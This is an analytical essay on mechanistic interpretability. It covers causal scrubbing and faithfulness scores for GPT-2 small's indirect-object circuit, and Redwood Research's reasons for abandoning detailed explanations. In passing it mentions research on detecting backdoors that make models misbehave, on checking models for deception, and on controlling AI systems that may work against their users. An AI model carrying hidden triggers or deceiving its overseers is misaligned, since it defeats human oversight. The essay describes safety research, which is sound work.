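Faithfulness alone settles little, as a comparison with a simpler circuit shows. The simpler circuit had about half as many heads as the full circuit and no backup or negative name movers, yet its logit difference was closer to the model's, within 0.1. It did much worse on completeness when the team removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, which is a good reason to prefer the full circuit. Under the adversarial search, however, both circuits failed about equally badly.

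In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) later applied stricter statistical tests to this circuit and five others. They tested whether the circuit and the model outperform each other equally often, whether the rest of the network retains any information about the model's performance, and whether any of the circuit's connections matter no more than randomly added ones. The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests. These are ideal standards, and only two circuits, both built by researchers into artificial models, passed all three. The circuits from trained models were still far better than random parts of the network.

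### Variengien's causal scrubbing

Variengien, a member of the team, later ran causal scrubbing on the circuit. As in the induction-head tests, each run paired the real prompt with a second one, which supplied the activations for every route the explanation leaves out. Here the second prompt used the same template with different names. He scored the results by logit difference rather than loss, so 0% means no preference between the two names in the real prompt.

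In the first experiment, the circuit's heads could communicate only along the connections in the published diagram, but all MLPs on those connections ran normally. This is the fairer test because the paper had made no claims about MLPs. The logit difference was 1.854, or 50% of the original.

In the second, Variengien kept only the direct connections between heads within the circuit and cut out the MLPs between them. He was still lenient about the circuit's inputs. For example, he left everything that feeds the queries of the S-inhibition heads undisturbed, so the test didn't require an explanation of where those heads attend. The logit difference was 0.831, or 22%.

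| Test | What receives the real prompt | Replacement for the rest | Logit difference | Share of the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The 26 heads, with all MLPs running | Mean output | 3.10 | 87% |
| Scrubbing, first experiment | The circuit's connections, including MLPs along them | Output on another prompt | 1.854 | 50% |
| Scrubbing, second experiment | Direct connections between the circuit's heads, and selected inputs | Output on another prompt | 0.831 | 22% |

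The results varied greatly between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. With 100 samples, the averages are uncertain by only about 6 points, so the drop from 50% to 22% is real. But if the results were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model chose the wrong name on about one prompt in five in the first experiment and more than one in three in the second. The intact model does so on fewer than one in a hundred. Variengien didn't know what caused the variation but suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model.

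He gave two reasons why a circuit that scored 87% could score 50%. The first is that resampling does more damage here than mean ablation. The difference can be large even for the same circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the published heads at 0.956 when the replacements were means and 0.644 when they were outputs from other prompts.

The second reason is that the faithfulness test isolates a set of heads, while scrubbing isolates a set of routes between heads. In the faithfulness test, a name mover receives the outputs of all the other heads in the circuit, including the induction heads. According to the explanation, the induction heads should influence it only through the S-inhibition heads. If the model also uses another route from the induction heads to the name mover, the faithfulness test includes that route's effect in the circuit's performance,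 while scrubbing blocks it.

The 87% therefore supports the claim that these heads, with the MLPs, are enough for most of the task. The 50% tests the wiring diagram and suggests that much of the useful information travels by routes the diagram omits. The 22% mainly shows how much the explanation depends on MLPs that nobody had explained. Variengien still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of routes for describing the behaviour. He concluded that the explanation was less good than he had thought from the faithfulness score, but that the new scores weren't low enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. His conclusion seems fair for the heads' main functions, which have separate support, but generous for the circuit as an end-to-end account.

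### Kisses, bones and the model's mistakes

All these scores are averages over prompts, so prompts on which the circuit's preference is too strong can offset those on which it is too weak. Replying to a reader, Variengien wrote that the circuit was incomplete in this respect because the team had never studied how individual prompts differ. He suggested that other components might take the object's meaning into account, since someone can give a bone to a dog, but a kiss more plausibly goes to a person.

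Later work supports this. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the circuit's predictions differ most from the model's. Across a million pairings of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement outputs, the average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. They suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, though their data included only eight objects.

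Zhang and colleagues studied the same gap by looking at the model's errors. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on about 0.9% of prompts. Under mean ablation, the published circuit matched 99.5% of the model's right choices but only 15.2% of its wrong ones. On the other errors, the circuit picked the right name, so it could not explain why the model got those prompts wrong.

They then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors and added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit. On new prompts, this raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

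The new heads worked largely through the old ones. For 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, Zhang and colleagues could make the original circuit fail by changing only what the S-inhibition heads passed to the name movers. Replacing the real object with "snack" in the input to the added heads corrected 107 of the 137 errors. So the published circuit included a real path to the answer but left out other influences on the answer, including the object. Those influences rarely change the answer, so they have little effect on an average score, but they matter more for predicting when the model will go wrong.

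### When both names occur twice

The stated algorithm removes every repeated name, so it should have no name left to output when both names occur twice. The prompts used to find the circuit did not include this case. Wang and colleagues tested it by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. A third mention of "John" instead of a second "Mary" did not hurt performance, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop.

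This prediction succeeded, but it was an easy one. The team acknowledged that people could have found such examples without the circuit. The algorithm also can't explain why the model still gave the right name a higher probability more than three quarters of the time.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind:

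| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the full model on prompts that the circuit's own algorithm can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. The original circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", because nothing else is repeated in the original prompts. Running the circuit alone therefore disables these heads at the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then receive information about only one repetition, always that of the wrong name, which steers the name movers away from that name. The high score results from what the experimenter chose to disable, not from how the model solves these prompts.

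They then searched for new circuits with the original method. Both new circuits used the same 26 heads as the original. Beyond the original 110 connections, the circuit for two mentions of "Mary" needed 10 more and the circuit for three needed 20 more, so that the duplicate-token and previous-token heads could also process the later mentions. These circuits reproduced about 77% of the model's logit difference. The model did better when the right name came first in the prompt. One previous-token head attends more strongly to whichever name came first, so it may help determine which name the model suppresses.

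A small test from 2026 shows more precisely where the algorithm goes wrong. It used sentences in which John and Mary go to either "Mary Park" or "Cedar Park". The duplicate-token heads responded to the second "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject. Yet over 128 matched pairs, the logit difference was only 0.23 lower on average with "Mary Park", and the model's accuracy was 94.5% instead of 95.4%. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", so GPT-2 small can detect a repeated name without removing it. The test only observed the heads, so it can't show what causes this behavior.

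The failure therefore counts mainly against the step "remove all names that are duplicated". In the original prompts, the repeated name is always the subject of the final clause, so suppressing repeated names and suppressing the subject give the same answers, and the team could not distinguish the two rules from its data. They can be distinguished by where the S-inhibition heads attend, which the team had listed among the things it didn't understand.

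On the new prompts, the circuit's heads are still important, but its published connections no longer reproduce the model's behaviour. Other changes of format have similar effects. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used an automatic method to find circuits for several versions of the task, varying the sentence structure, the number of people or the kind of name. They compared seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other version, and in the seventh neither did. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for individual prompts and found that the circuits formed separate clusters according to the order of the names in the first clause. All these results would fit a model that reuses heads across prompts but connects them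 in partly different ways.

### The team's own lessons

The circuit's discoverers anticipated several of these problems. They had proposed one circuit for the whole task, but they thought the model probably used subtly different circuits for different templates. As evidence, they noted that the model's logit difference varied between prompts by about 40% of its mean, which they could not explain.

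The researchers had most difficulty with behaviour that many components produce together, each contributing a little. For example, no small group of earlier heads accounted for the attention of the S-inhibition heads, so tracing the largest effects backwards stopped working there. They suspected that most of what language models do is like this, consisting of many correlations and rules of thumb spread over the network. A short list of important heads would always leave much of the performance on such behaviour unexplained.

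They had also chosen the task because it looked tractable. It has a definite answer and a simple algorithm whose separate steps they expected to correspond to separate components, and it seemed likely to depend on one circuit rather than many. They called this "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good, and warned that the task was probably not representative of the behaviours people might most want to understand. The 50% therefore comes from a task chosen to be easy, and the team gave no reason to expect a higher score for a typical behaviour.

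## 2022–2026: Why Redwood Research gave up on detailed explanations

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing on 3 December 2022, it expected the method to be "a big part of the methodology" for its future interpretability work and was optimistic about scaling it to larger models. Within a few months, Redwood had abandoned interpretability.

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who had both worked on causal scrubbing, give the fullest account of what happened in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. They released it on 4 January 2026, about five months after recording it, so they were describing events nearly three years in the past. Comments posted under the original work in 2023 and 2024 better reflect what team members thought nearer the time, and they don't always match the later account.

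Redwood took up interpretability in late 2021, after Anthropic's researchers shared the unpublished work that became *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Shlegeris was Redwood's chief technology officer and led its interpretability research when he appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking in June 2022. He had been drawn to the field partly because he thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now considers that reason the worst part of the decision, because the skill turned out to matter little for producing useful results.

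### The scores arrive

In about November 2022, the team began to realise that the explanations it was scrubbing were substantially incomplete. Shlegeris recalled that the team had believed it had good explanations of some behaviours, and that the low numbers "kind of shook us a little".

The scores were discouraging, and so was a separate project that Greenblatt had been working on, most of which Redwood never published. Shlegeris concluded from that project that what models do is "cursed and complicated".

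### "Is" or "was"

Greenblatt wanted to know how very small language models, with two to four layers, decide whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". His approach was to rewrite the model as a sum of terms of increasing order. Schematically, for a text made up of the words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on:

preference for "is" = constant + Σ a(wᵢ) + Σ b(wᵢ, wⱼ) + Σ c(wᵢ, wⱼ, wₖ) + …

The first-order terms, a, give the effect of each word on its own. The second-order terms, b, give what a pair of words adds beyond their separate effects, and the third-order terms do the same for triples. For example, suppose "yesterday" and "ago" each lower the preference for "is" by 2. A text with both words is hardly more likely to be about the past than a text with one, so the model might lower its preference by only 2.5 in total. The second-order term for the pair is then +1.5, which corrects for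 counting the same evidence twice.

The sum would have explained the preference if a few low-order terms had covered most of it and each group of terms had followed a rule a person could state. Greenblatt instead found a very large number of small heuristics. In one, the model attended slightly more to a word if it was capitalised, and something else subtracted from the effect. A typical piece of the computation added up the contributions of single words, subtracted a second-order adjustment, applied a third-order one, and then passed the result through an MLP that did something he couldn't characterise.

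He called all of this "just a huge mess". He saw no easy way to write it down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another machine-learning model.

The method also required a lot of computation. A passage of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five, and Redwood wrote a lot of code to make the higher-order terms feasible to compute. Greenblatt got further with custom "polynomial" language models, which are easier to split into terms of different orders. He also studied plots of the second- and third-order terms and read an enormous amount of random web text to see what the model was responding to.

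No paper lets readers check any of this, so they can't see how many heuristics he found, how much of the preference each order accounted for, or whether a different way of dividing up the model would have been tidier. Greenblatt himself wasn't sure that his terms were at the right level of abstraction, although he didn't think they were obviously worse than other researchers' terms. He also warned that results from such small models may not fully transfer to larger ones, but his impression was that larger models are mostly no easier to understand.

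The study is therefore testimony from someone who looked unusually hard, and I would not put it on a level with the published tests.

It fits the indirect-object team's suspicion about rules of thumb spread across the network, but that team also worked at Redwood, so the two impressions aren't fully independent.

### Behaviours chosen because they are easy

Shlegeris thought the choice of behaviour made the study novel. Interpretability researchers usually pick a behaviour that looks easy to understand, as the indirect-object team admitted doing. Greenblatt instead picked what Shlegeris called a "semi-randomly-selected big effect", the choice between "is" and "was". That choice accounts for a relatively large part of a language model's loss, and anything in a text that helps predict the right word is relevant.

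This test is harder because it removes a selection effect. Researchers who search for a behaviour they can explain, and then explain it, show that at least one explainable behaviour exists. They learn little about the rest of the model, which matters to anyone who hopes to understand a whole network or rule out hidden dangers in it.

According to Greenblatt, the same selection happens again after researchers have settled on a behaviour. They look for a way of dividing up the model that highlights easily understood parts, instead of dividing up the whole effect and ranking the parts by importance. If strengthening mechanism Y changes behaviour X as predicted, that shows only that Y is one of the ways the model does X. There may be many other small mechanisms, and Y may not even be the largest. Greenblatt complained that researchers often don't ask what fraction of the effect their mechanism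 accounts for.

The argument about selection is sound, but "is" versus "was" is only one behaviour, and it may be hard to explain for a reason that has little to do with neural networks. A person writing down every clue to the next verb's tense would also need a long list. A model that had learned each clue cleanly would still look complicated when someone studied all of them together.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave a reason to expect the mess to be general. Biologists can describe a cell in terms of proteins because the parts of a protein are attached to each other, and so interact far more with each other than with anything else. Shlegeris thought activations in a neural network don't form clumps of this kind. If so, any description at a higher level than the basic arithmetic of the architecture may lose a lot of information. They offered this as a conjecture, and Greenblatt added that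 it didn't mean there was no hope.

### December 2022: Rethinking the case for the field

That December, Redwood was running REMIX, a bootcamp in mechanistic interpretability. During a week-long break, Shlegeris asked himself whether the research deserved so much effort. He thought about what it means to understand a model and what to conclude when the obvious measure of progress gives poor results, and he became much more pessimistic. Greenblatt remembered that both of them had already lost a good deal of confidence before the bootcamp started.

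Besides being disappointed by the scores, Redwood's researchers had come to distrust the literature. Greenblatt said they felt "gaslit somewhat", because papers had given the impression that researchers understood more, and had pinned down their hypotheses more firmly, than was the case. He thought some papers had specific flaws and others gave the wrong impression through their general tone, but he allowed that Redwood might not have read them carefully enough. The work on induction heads supports both explanations. Olsson and colleagues had overstated how well researchers understood small models, but some of them guessed the low scrubbing score roughly right.

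The team also questioned what detailed explanations were for. It listed problems that nobody could solve without looking inside a model, and asked what the first research project on each should be. Usually that project didn't involve producing explanations that a person could understand. When Redwood Research published the original post, much of its interest in causal scrubbing already came from schemes in which a computer would manipulate explanations that nobody needed to understand, for example to check whether a powerful model and a weaker, trusted one act alike for different reasons. The team also conceded in the post that the thinking of powerful AI systems might be too complex for any understandable explanation to exist.

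Finally, simpler methods kept performing better. Around this time the team worked on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in running models. It started with sophisticated methods, some of them related to causal scrubbing, and found that simple baselines did better. Greenblatt concluded that without very good benchmarks it is hard to show that a complicated method beats a simple one. In 2023 Redwood turned to building such benchmarks and comparing methods on practical problems.

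An outside critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), suggests that Redwood stopped mainly because of this last consideration. It argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Redwood's own accounts don't single out one reason as clearly. Low scores and an overconfident literature are reasons to doubt the explanations that existed in 2022, whereas the lack of a clear use and the success of simpler methods would have been reasons to stop even if every explanation had scored 100%.

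### 2023: Second thoughts about the scores

A few months after Redwood Research published its causal scrubbing post, a co-author commented under it that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," they wrote, thanking Tao Lin, among others, for pressing the point. In November 2022 the co-author had considered the explanations "seriously, problematically incomplete", but by the time of the comment, in 2023, they were "much more agnostic".

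The author still thought the scores were too low for the explanations to be obviously fine. A score of around 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. Judging a lower score required knowing how useful a partly correct explanation is, and nobody had worked that out. The existing explanations might be good enough for making AI systems safe, or they might be "so wrong as to be basically useless". The author proposed to find out by testing whether people could use an explanation to do something, such as construct inputs that fool the model.

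The comment gives the scores for the induction and bracket explanations as "numbers like 20% and 50%". The published scores are higher, at 35% for the standard induction explanation, 86% for the refined version, and 72% for the full bracket explanation. The comment doesn't explain the difference.

Low figures came up again in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue of 1 December 2023 between Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, including Shlegeris. The sceptical side suggested that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of what induction heads do. Nanda found this "crazy low" and proposed replacing the heads with a short program that performs strict induction, then measuring how much of the loss it recovers compared with mean ablation. The sceptics then guessed 10–20%, which they said seemed about right given the causal scrubbing results. Strict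 induction is a narrower hypothesis than those Redwood published, and the scale is different, so the guess doesn't contradict the 35%. But anyone who knew the work only from such conversations would think the published explanations had scored worse than they did.

The two sides also disagreed about what a partial explanation shows. The sceptics claimed that induction heads don't exist, if the term means heads that are well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction. Nanda replied that he had never required the heads to do only induction. He argued that if everything inside a model were a mess, nobody would have found heads that look so much like induction in model after model. He took the heads as evidence that models aren't completely incomprehensible, but accepted that they might also be evidence against a very clean and sparse structure. This also seems the right way to read the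 scores, which rule out the simplest explanations of these heads but don't show that the heads lack structure.

Greenblatt was milder in the dialogue than he was later. He thought mechanistic interpretability was far from useful and saw no plausible account of how it would solve the central problems, such as checking a model for deception. But he still called it a reasonable bet for some resources.

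### January 2024: "I wish we'd never bothered"

Shlegeris reviewed causal scrubbing in January 2024 for the forum's annual review of older posts. He still considered it the most reasonable way to measure how much of a behaviour someone has explained, "by a pretty large margin". But he wrote that its core contribution was "to produce negative results about interpretability", and that he was glad these results had led Redwood to abandon the subject.

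He went well beyond the agnosticism of the 2023 comment. He didn't expect interpretability research ever to produce very faithful explanations of non-toy models, and he thought nobody had produced one so far, so measures of faithfulness, including his own, no longer mattered much to him. "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations," he wrote, and he also regretted researching interpretability at all.

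Besides the original case studies, the review cites "mediocre results" for the indirect-object circuit, which Variengien had scrubbed. Those results fit the firmer view, but the scores can't support it alone, because they cover a handful of explanations that a few people worked on for a limited time. Concluding from them that detailed explanations are "infeasible" also requires a judgment about how models work in general. Redwood's most direct evidence on that question is the "is" versus "was" study, which readers can't examine, so they have to take much of the 2024 verdict on trust.

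The replies narrowed the claim. One listed cases in which causal scrubbing had worked well on toy or tiny models. Its author had applied their own version of the test to published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic and a related task, and the modular-arithmetic explanation held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of interpretability puzzles, in which the solver works out what a small network computes. Shlegeris had excepted toy models, so these cases don't contradict him, but they show that some explanations do pass the test.

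Thomas Kwa asked whether Shlegeris also thought it infeasible to find a circuit that had no labels for what its parts compute but was good enough for some practical purpose. Someone replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that people can fully understand. They had no strong opinion about unlabeled circuits and expected the answer to depend on the architecture and on how small the circuit had to be.

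### What they would have done instead

On the podcast, Greenblatt suggested that "not do interpretability" would have been a reasonable policy, and Shlegeris agreed. He would rather have spent the time thinking about how AI development was likely to unfold and what a realistic safety plan would look like. That kind of thinking later led Redwood to its research on controlling AI systems that may be working against their users.

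If Redwood had still studied the insides of models, he would have wanted its researchers to work like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting, measuring simple things about how networks train and work, and reporting what they saw. Redwood had instead spent much of its time developing methods and then tested them only a little. He wished they had looked for basic experiments that it was crazy nobody had run, and started with the easiest.

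Some of this reflects on Redwood more than on interpretability. Greenblatt said many of their mistakes happened because they weren't very good researchers at the time and had poor instincts about when to give up and how to get a quick first result. He had spent too long on infrastructure. Shlegeris thought the laboratory was best at planning for messy situations with limited resources, whereas ambitious interpretability aims to succeed so completely that such planning is unnecessary. A group with other strengths might have drawn a different conclusion from the same scores.

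Shlegeris and Greenblatt also acknowledged that they differed in temperament from other researchers. Shlegeris said that they had sincerely hoped to explain "is" versus "was" and were annoyed when they failed, whereas others were readier to look for what the field could do and publish that. He thought their grumpiness had some value because it kept the original goals in view. Greenblatt asked what had become of the hope, reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, of turning whole networks into readable code, and whether people had quietly given up on it. Yet Shlegeris also said that he now believes interpretability research is worthwhile for other reasons, and his regret is limited to Redwood's choice and the goal of faithful explanations.

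### How much the results influenced others

Shlegeris wrote in his review that, as far as he could tell, Redwood's negative results hadn't had much influence on other people's work, and that there had been little follow-up. He doesn't believe the low scores pushed the whole field towards automated search, sparse features and practical tests.

He suspected several causes. The method is moderately annoying to implement, and it makes researchers' explanations look bad, so they have little incentive to get it working. He also thought the field cared too little about checking whether explanations are faithful, and that Redwood had not convinced many people that a low score means an explanation is wrong in an important way.

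The discussion under Redwood Research's post supports parts of this. A reader who asked for the software was first advised to write it from scratch, because Redwood's version was probably more trouble than it was worth. Redwood did release it later. The running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Another early reader liked the idea but worried that it "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit", and someone who thinks that has no reason to change their approach when an explanation scores 50%.

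The method had more influence than the negative results. An author of ACDC, an automatic procedure for finding circuits, wrote in the same discussion that causal scrubbing had inspired it. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) came from researchers whom Redwood had supported with code, teaching materials and computing power. It mainly addressed the opposite error, wrong explanations that pass. This can happen when scrubbing makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others, so the average loss doesn't change. By early 2026 more than 60 posts and comments on two related forums linked to the original post, but these include reading lists, podcast transcripts and Redwood's own companion posts, so the count is a better measure of how well known the work was than of how many people used it.

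Redwood's positive result, the indirect-object circuit, probably did more. Shlegeris had urged the team to find the biggest circuit ever, and he thinks their paper helped the field, if only by showing that things don't work out as nicely as one would like. Researchers were still testing and extending the circuit in 2026.

Other people did become less ambitious later. Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely but now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. He had debated these questions with Redwood in 2023, so its arguments may have contributed, but so may the year and a half of further research he had seen since then.

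In May 2025, Shlegeris commented on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post in which Nanda argued against relying on interpretability alone. Shlegeris agreed with most of it and added that he had been "dismayed for the last several years" by how much people still emphasized interpretability as a safety strategy.

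## What the unrecovered loss means and how much would be enough

By 2023, even one of causal scrubbing's co-authors no longer knew what the loss-recovered scores meant. Loss may go unrecovered because the explanation is wrong, or because the test damages the model in ways that have little to do with the explanation. Even when the explanation is at fault, someone has to decide how much unrecovered loss is too much. Researchers disagreed about both what the unrecovered loss meant and how much was acceptable.

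### Where the scale starts

The induction-head scores look very different from another starting point. Redwood Research put 0% at a loss of 0.213, the model's loss when its two induction heads receive the wrong text. Suppose it had put 0% at 5 nats, roughly the loss of a predictor that gives each correct token a probability of 0.7%. The same losses would then produce these scores:

| Test | Loss | Redwood's scale | Scale starting at 5 nats |
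|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong text for both induction heads | 0.213 | 0% | 98.9% |
| Standard story | 0.194 | 35% | 99.3% |
| Fourth revision | 0.167 | 86% | 99.9% |
| Full model | 0.160 | 100% | 100% |

Neither scale is wrong, but someone who saw only the last column would think the standard story was nearly perfect. Redwood's scale covers only what the two heads contribute, while the other covers all of the model's predictions, most of which come from parts the test never disturbs.

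High percentages can mislead in the same way when a circuit covers a whole task. Suppose random guessing has a loss of 10 nats, the full model has a loss of 2.1 and the circuit has a loss of 2.6. The circuit recovers (10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1), or 93.7%. But a far smaller model might also reach 2.6. If so, the score is not evidence that the circuit contains anything the smaller model lacks.

Many circuit papers avoid choosing a number by starting from the fully ablated model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this version:

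faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

The starting point for the score depends on the kind of ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced every activation in the model with its mean, the model still picked the right sport about 33% of the time, no better than guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about a player of another sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because the replacements pointed to a wrong answer. If the full model were always right, a circuit that was right 60% of the time would score 40% from the first starting point and 60% from the second.

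Like loss recovered, this score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) looked for circuits that handle temporarily ambiguous sentences. One circuit in the small model Pythia-70M scored 3.48, so its preference between the two readings was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's. Another, in a Gemma model, scored 0.07.

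### Wrong explanations that pass, and nearly right ones that fail

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a particular order, and the paper scored all 24 possible claims about that order. The scrubbed loss tracked how wrong each claim was. This was a favourable case because the program never made a mistake, so scrubbing could only make its answers worse.

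A program that makes mistakes leaves room for errors to cancel. In another test, the program added up a list of numbers but always gave a total that was 2 too high. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The team tested the false claim that the program ignores this last number, which allows scrubbing to swap it freely:

- In a quarter of cases, −1 replaces 1. The total falls by 2, which happens to correct the program's mistake, so the error is 0.
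- In another quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.
- In the remaining half, the number stays the same, and the error is still 2.

The average error is 2, the same as before. With shuffled labels it is 6, so the false claim recovers 100% of the loss. The post's other example of cancellation is less convincing because its model does no better than chance. The baseline loss and the model's own loss are therefore equal, and the formula for loss recovered divides by zero.

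Comparing errors input by input would expose the false claim, because half of them change by 2. Averaging is still reasonable when the aim is to explain why a model performs well, because an explanation shouldn't be penalised for omitting random noise that makes some answers slightly better and others slightly worse. That reasoning doesn't apply when the aim is to predict mistakes. The indirect-object circuit, for example, matched the model's average but missed most of its errors.

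Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compared scrubbing with two similar tests and found that each accepts some explanations that another rejects. Three of their cases show what scrubbing can and can't detect:

- **An invented mechanism.** A network always gives the same output. An explanation can describe any internal machinery at all and still pass, because scrubbing checks only the output.
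- **A duplicate.** A network does the same calculation twice and averages the results. An explanation that mentions only one copy fails, because scrubbing randomises the other. A test that checks each step of the explanation separately would accept it.
- **A chaotic calculation.** A network simulates a double pendulum, whose path depends extremely sensitively on small differences. The explanation uses the right equations but rounds numbers a little more coarsely. Checked step by step, it is almost perfect. Over a long enough simulation, scrubbing makes it look completely wrong.

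The pendulum example is the best argument that a nearly correct explanation can score low. It is unclear how often language models amplify small errors like this, but the bracket checker did something similar on a smaller scale, since a single misleading input could reverse its answer.

In a reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's authors rejected the complaint that scrubbing sets the bar too high. They argued that scrubbing tests a strong prediction derived from the explanation, that making all the permitted swaps together leaves the average result unchanged. If the prediction fails, the explanation must be false, although a false explanation can still pass. This logic is correct, and it means that the standard induction story is false as Redwood stated it. But the pendulum example shows that the size of the failure is a poor guide to how far an explanation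 is from the truth.

### When the rest of the network compensates

Ablation is easiest to interpret when the rest of the network keeps working as before. The indirect-object team had already found backup heads that took over when the team disabled the main ones. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for such compensation, which they call self-repair, on ordinary text in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B.

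They began with a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct token's score without passing through later components. If nothing compensates, replacing the head's output should lower the score by about that much. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but resampling it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effects were largest. The repair was incomplete on average but varied widely between tokens, from negligible to so strong that the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation.

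Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic rather than from a backup. Before computing the token scores, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size, a step called LayerNorm. If a head agrees with the rest of the stream, removing its output makes the stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda derive

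change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. Take a correct token with a score of 15, a head whose direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. A 2% difference in scaling has hidden more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm accounts for a substantial share of self-repair, possibly 30%. MLP neurons account for some of the rest, a few at a time and different ones for different prompts.

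Rushing and Nanda found repair even when they used resampling. This qualifies one of Redwood's arguments for the method, that it wouldn't trigger a backup the model had learned for a missing component. Resampling may still trigger somewhat less repair than mean or zero ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, LayerNorm amplified the remaining scores on 91% of the selected tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

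However, self-repair is a weak explanation for low scores. If a head is wrongly left out of an explanation and the model compensates, the mistake does less damage and the score goes up. A test that also randomises the backups prevents this compensation and may reveal the mistake. Self-repair therefore helps explain why components that look unimportant one at a time can matter a great deal together.

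*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows this for the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups with a score between 0.60 and 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that accounted for the removal of other heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97. The second ranking did better with each of four kinds of replacement, so which heads were removed together mattered more here than what replaced them.

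### One circuit, many scores

For tests of whole circuits, the replacement and several smaller choices matter much more. Miller and colleagues listed six decisions a researcher has to make, including whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what to insert, and at which positions in the text. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same decisions.

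They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%, while varying the procedure:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With ablation only where the circuit specifies no activity, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches what the circuit's discoverers had claimed.
- Using outputs from other prompts instead of means lowered the score.
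- Ignoring the circuit's claims about token positions also lowered it.
- Averaging over more prompts to calculate the means raised it.
- The circuit scored higher on prompts that mention the subject's name first.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The score also depended on whether researchers averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. In the real data, some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

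Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny artificial transformer that calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection, whereas resampling preserves it, so the connection can be left out. Similarly, on the indirect-object task, the circuit has to determine that a name comes next under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

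This argument is persuasive for zero and mean ablation, but it can't explain all the variation. The task has nothing to do with whether a researcher averages before or after dividing, or with how many prompts they use to compute a mean.

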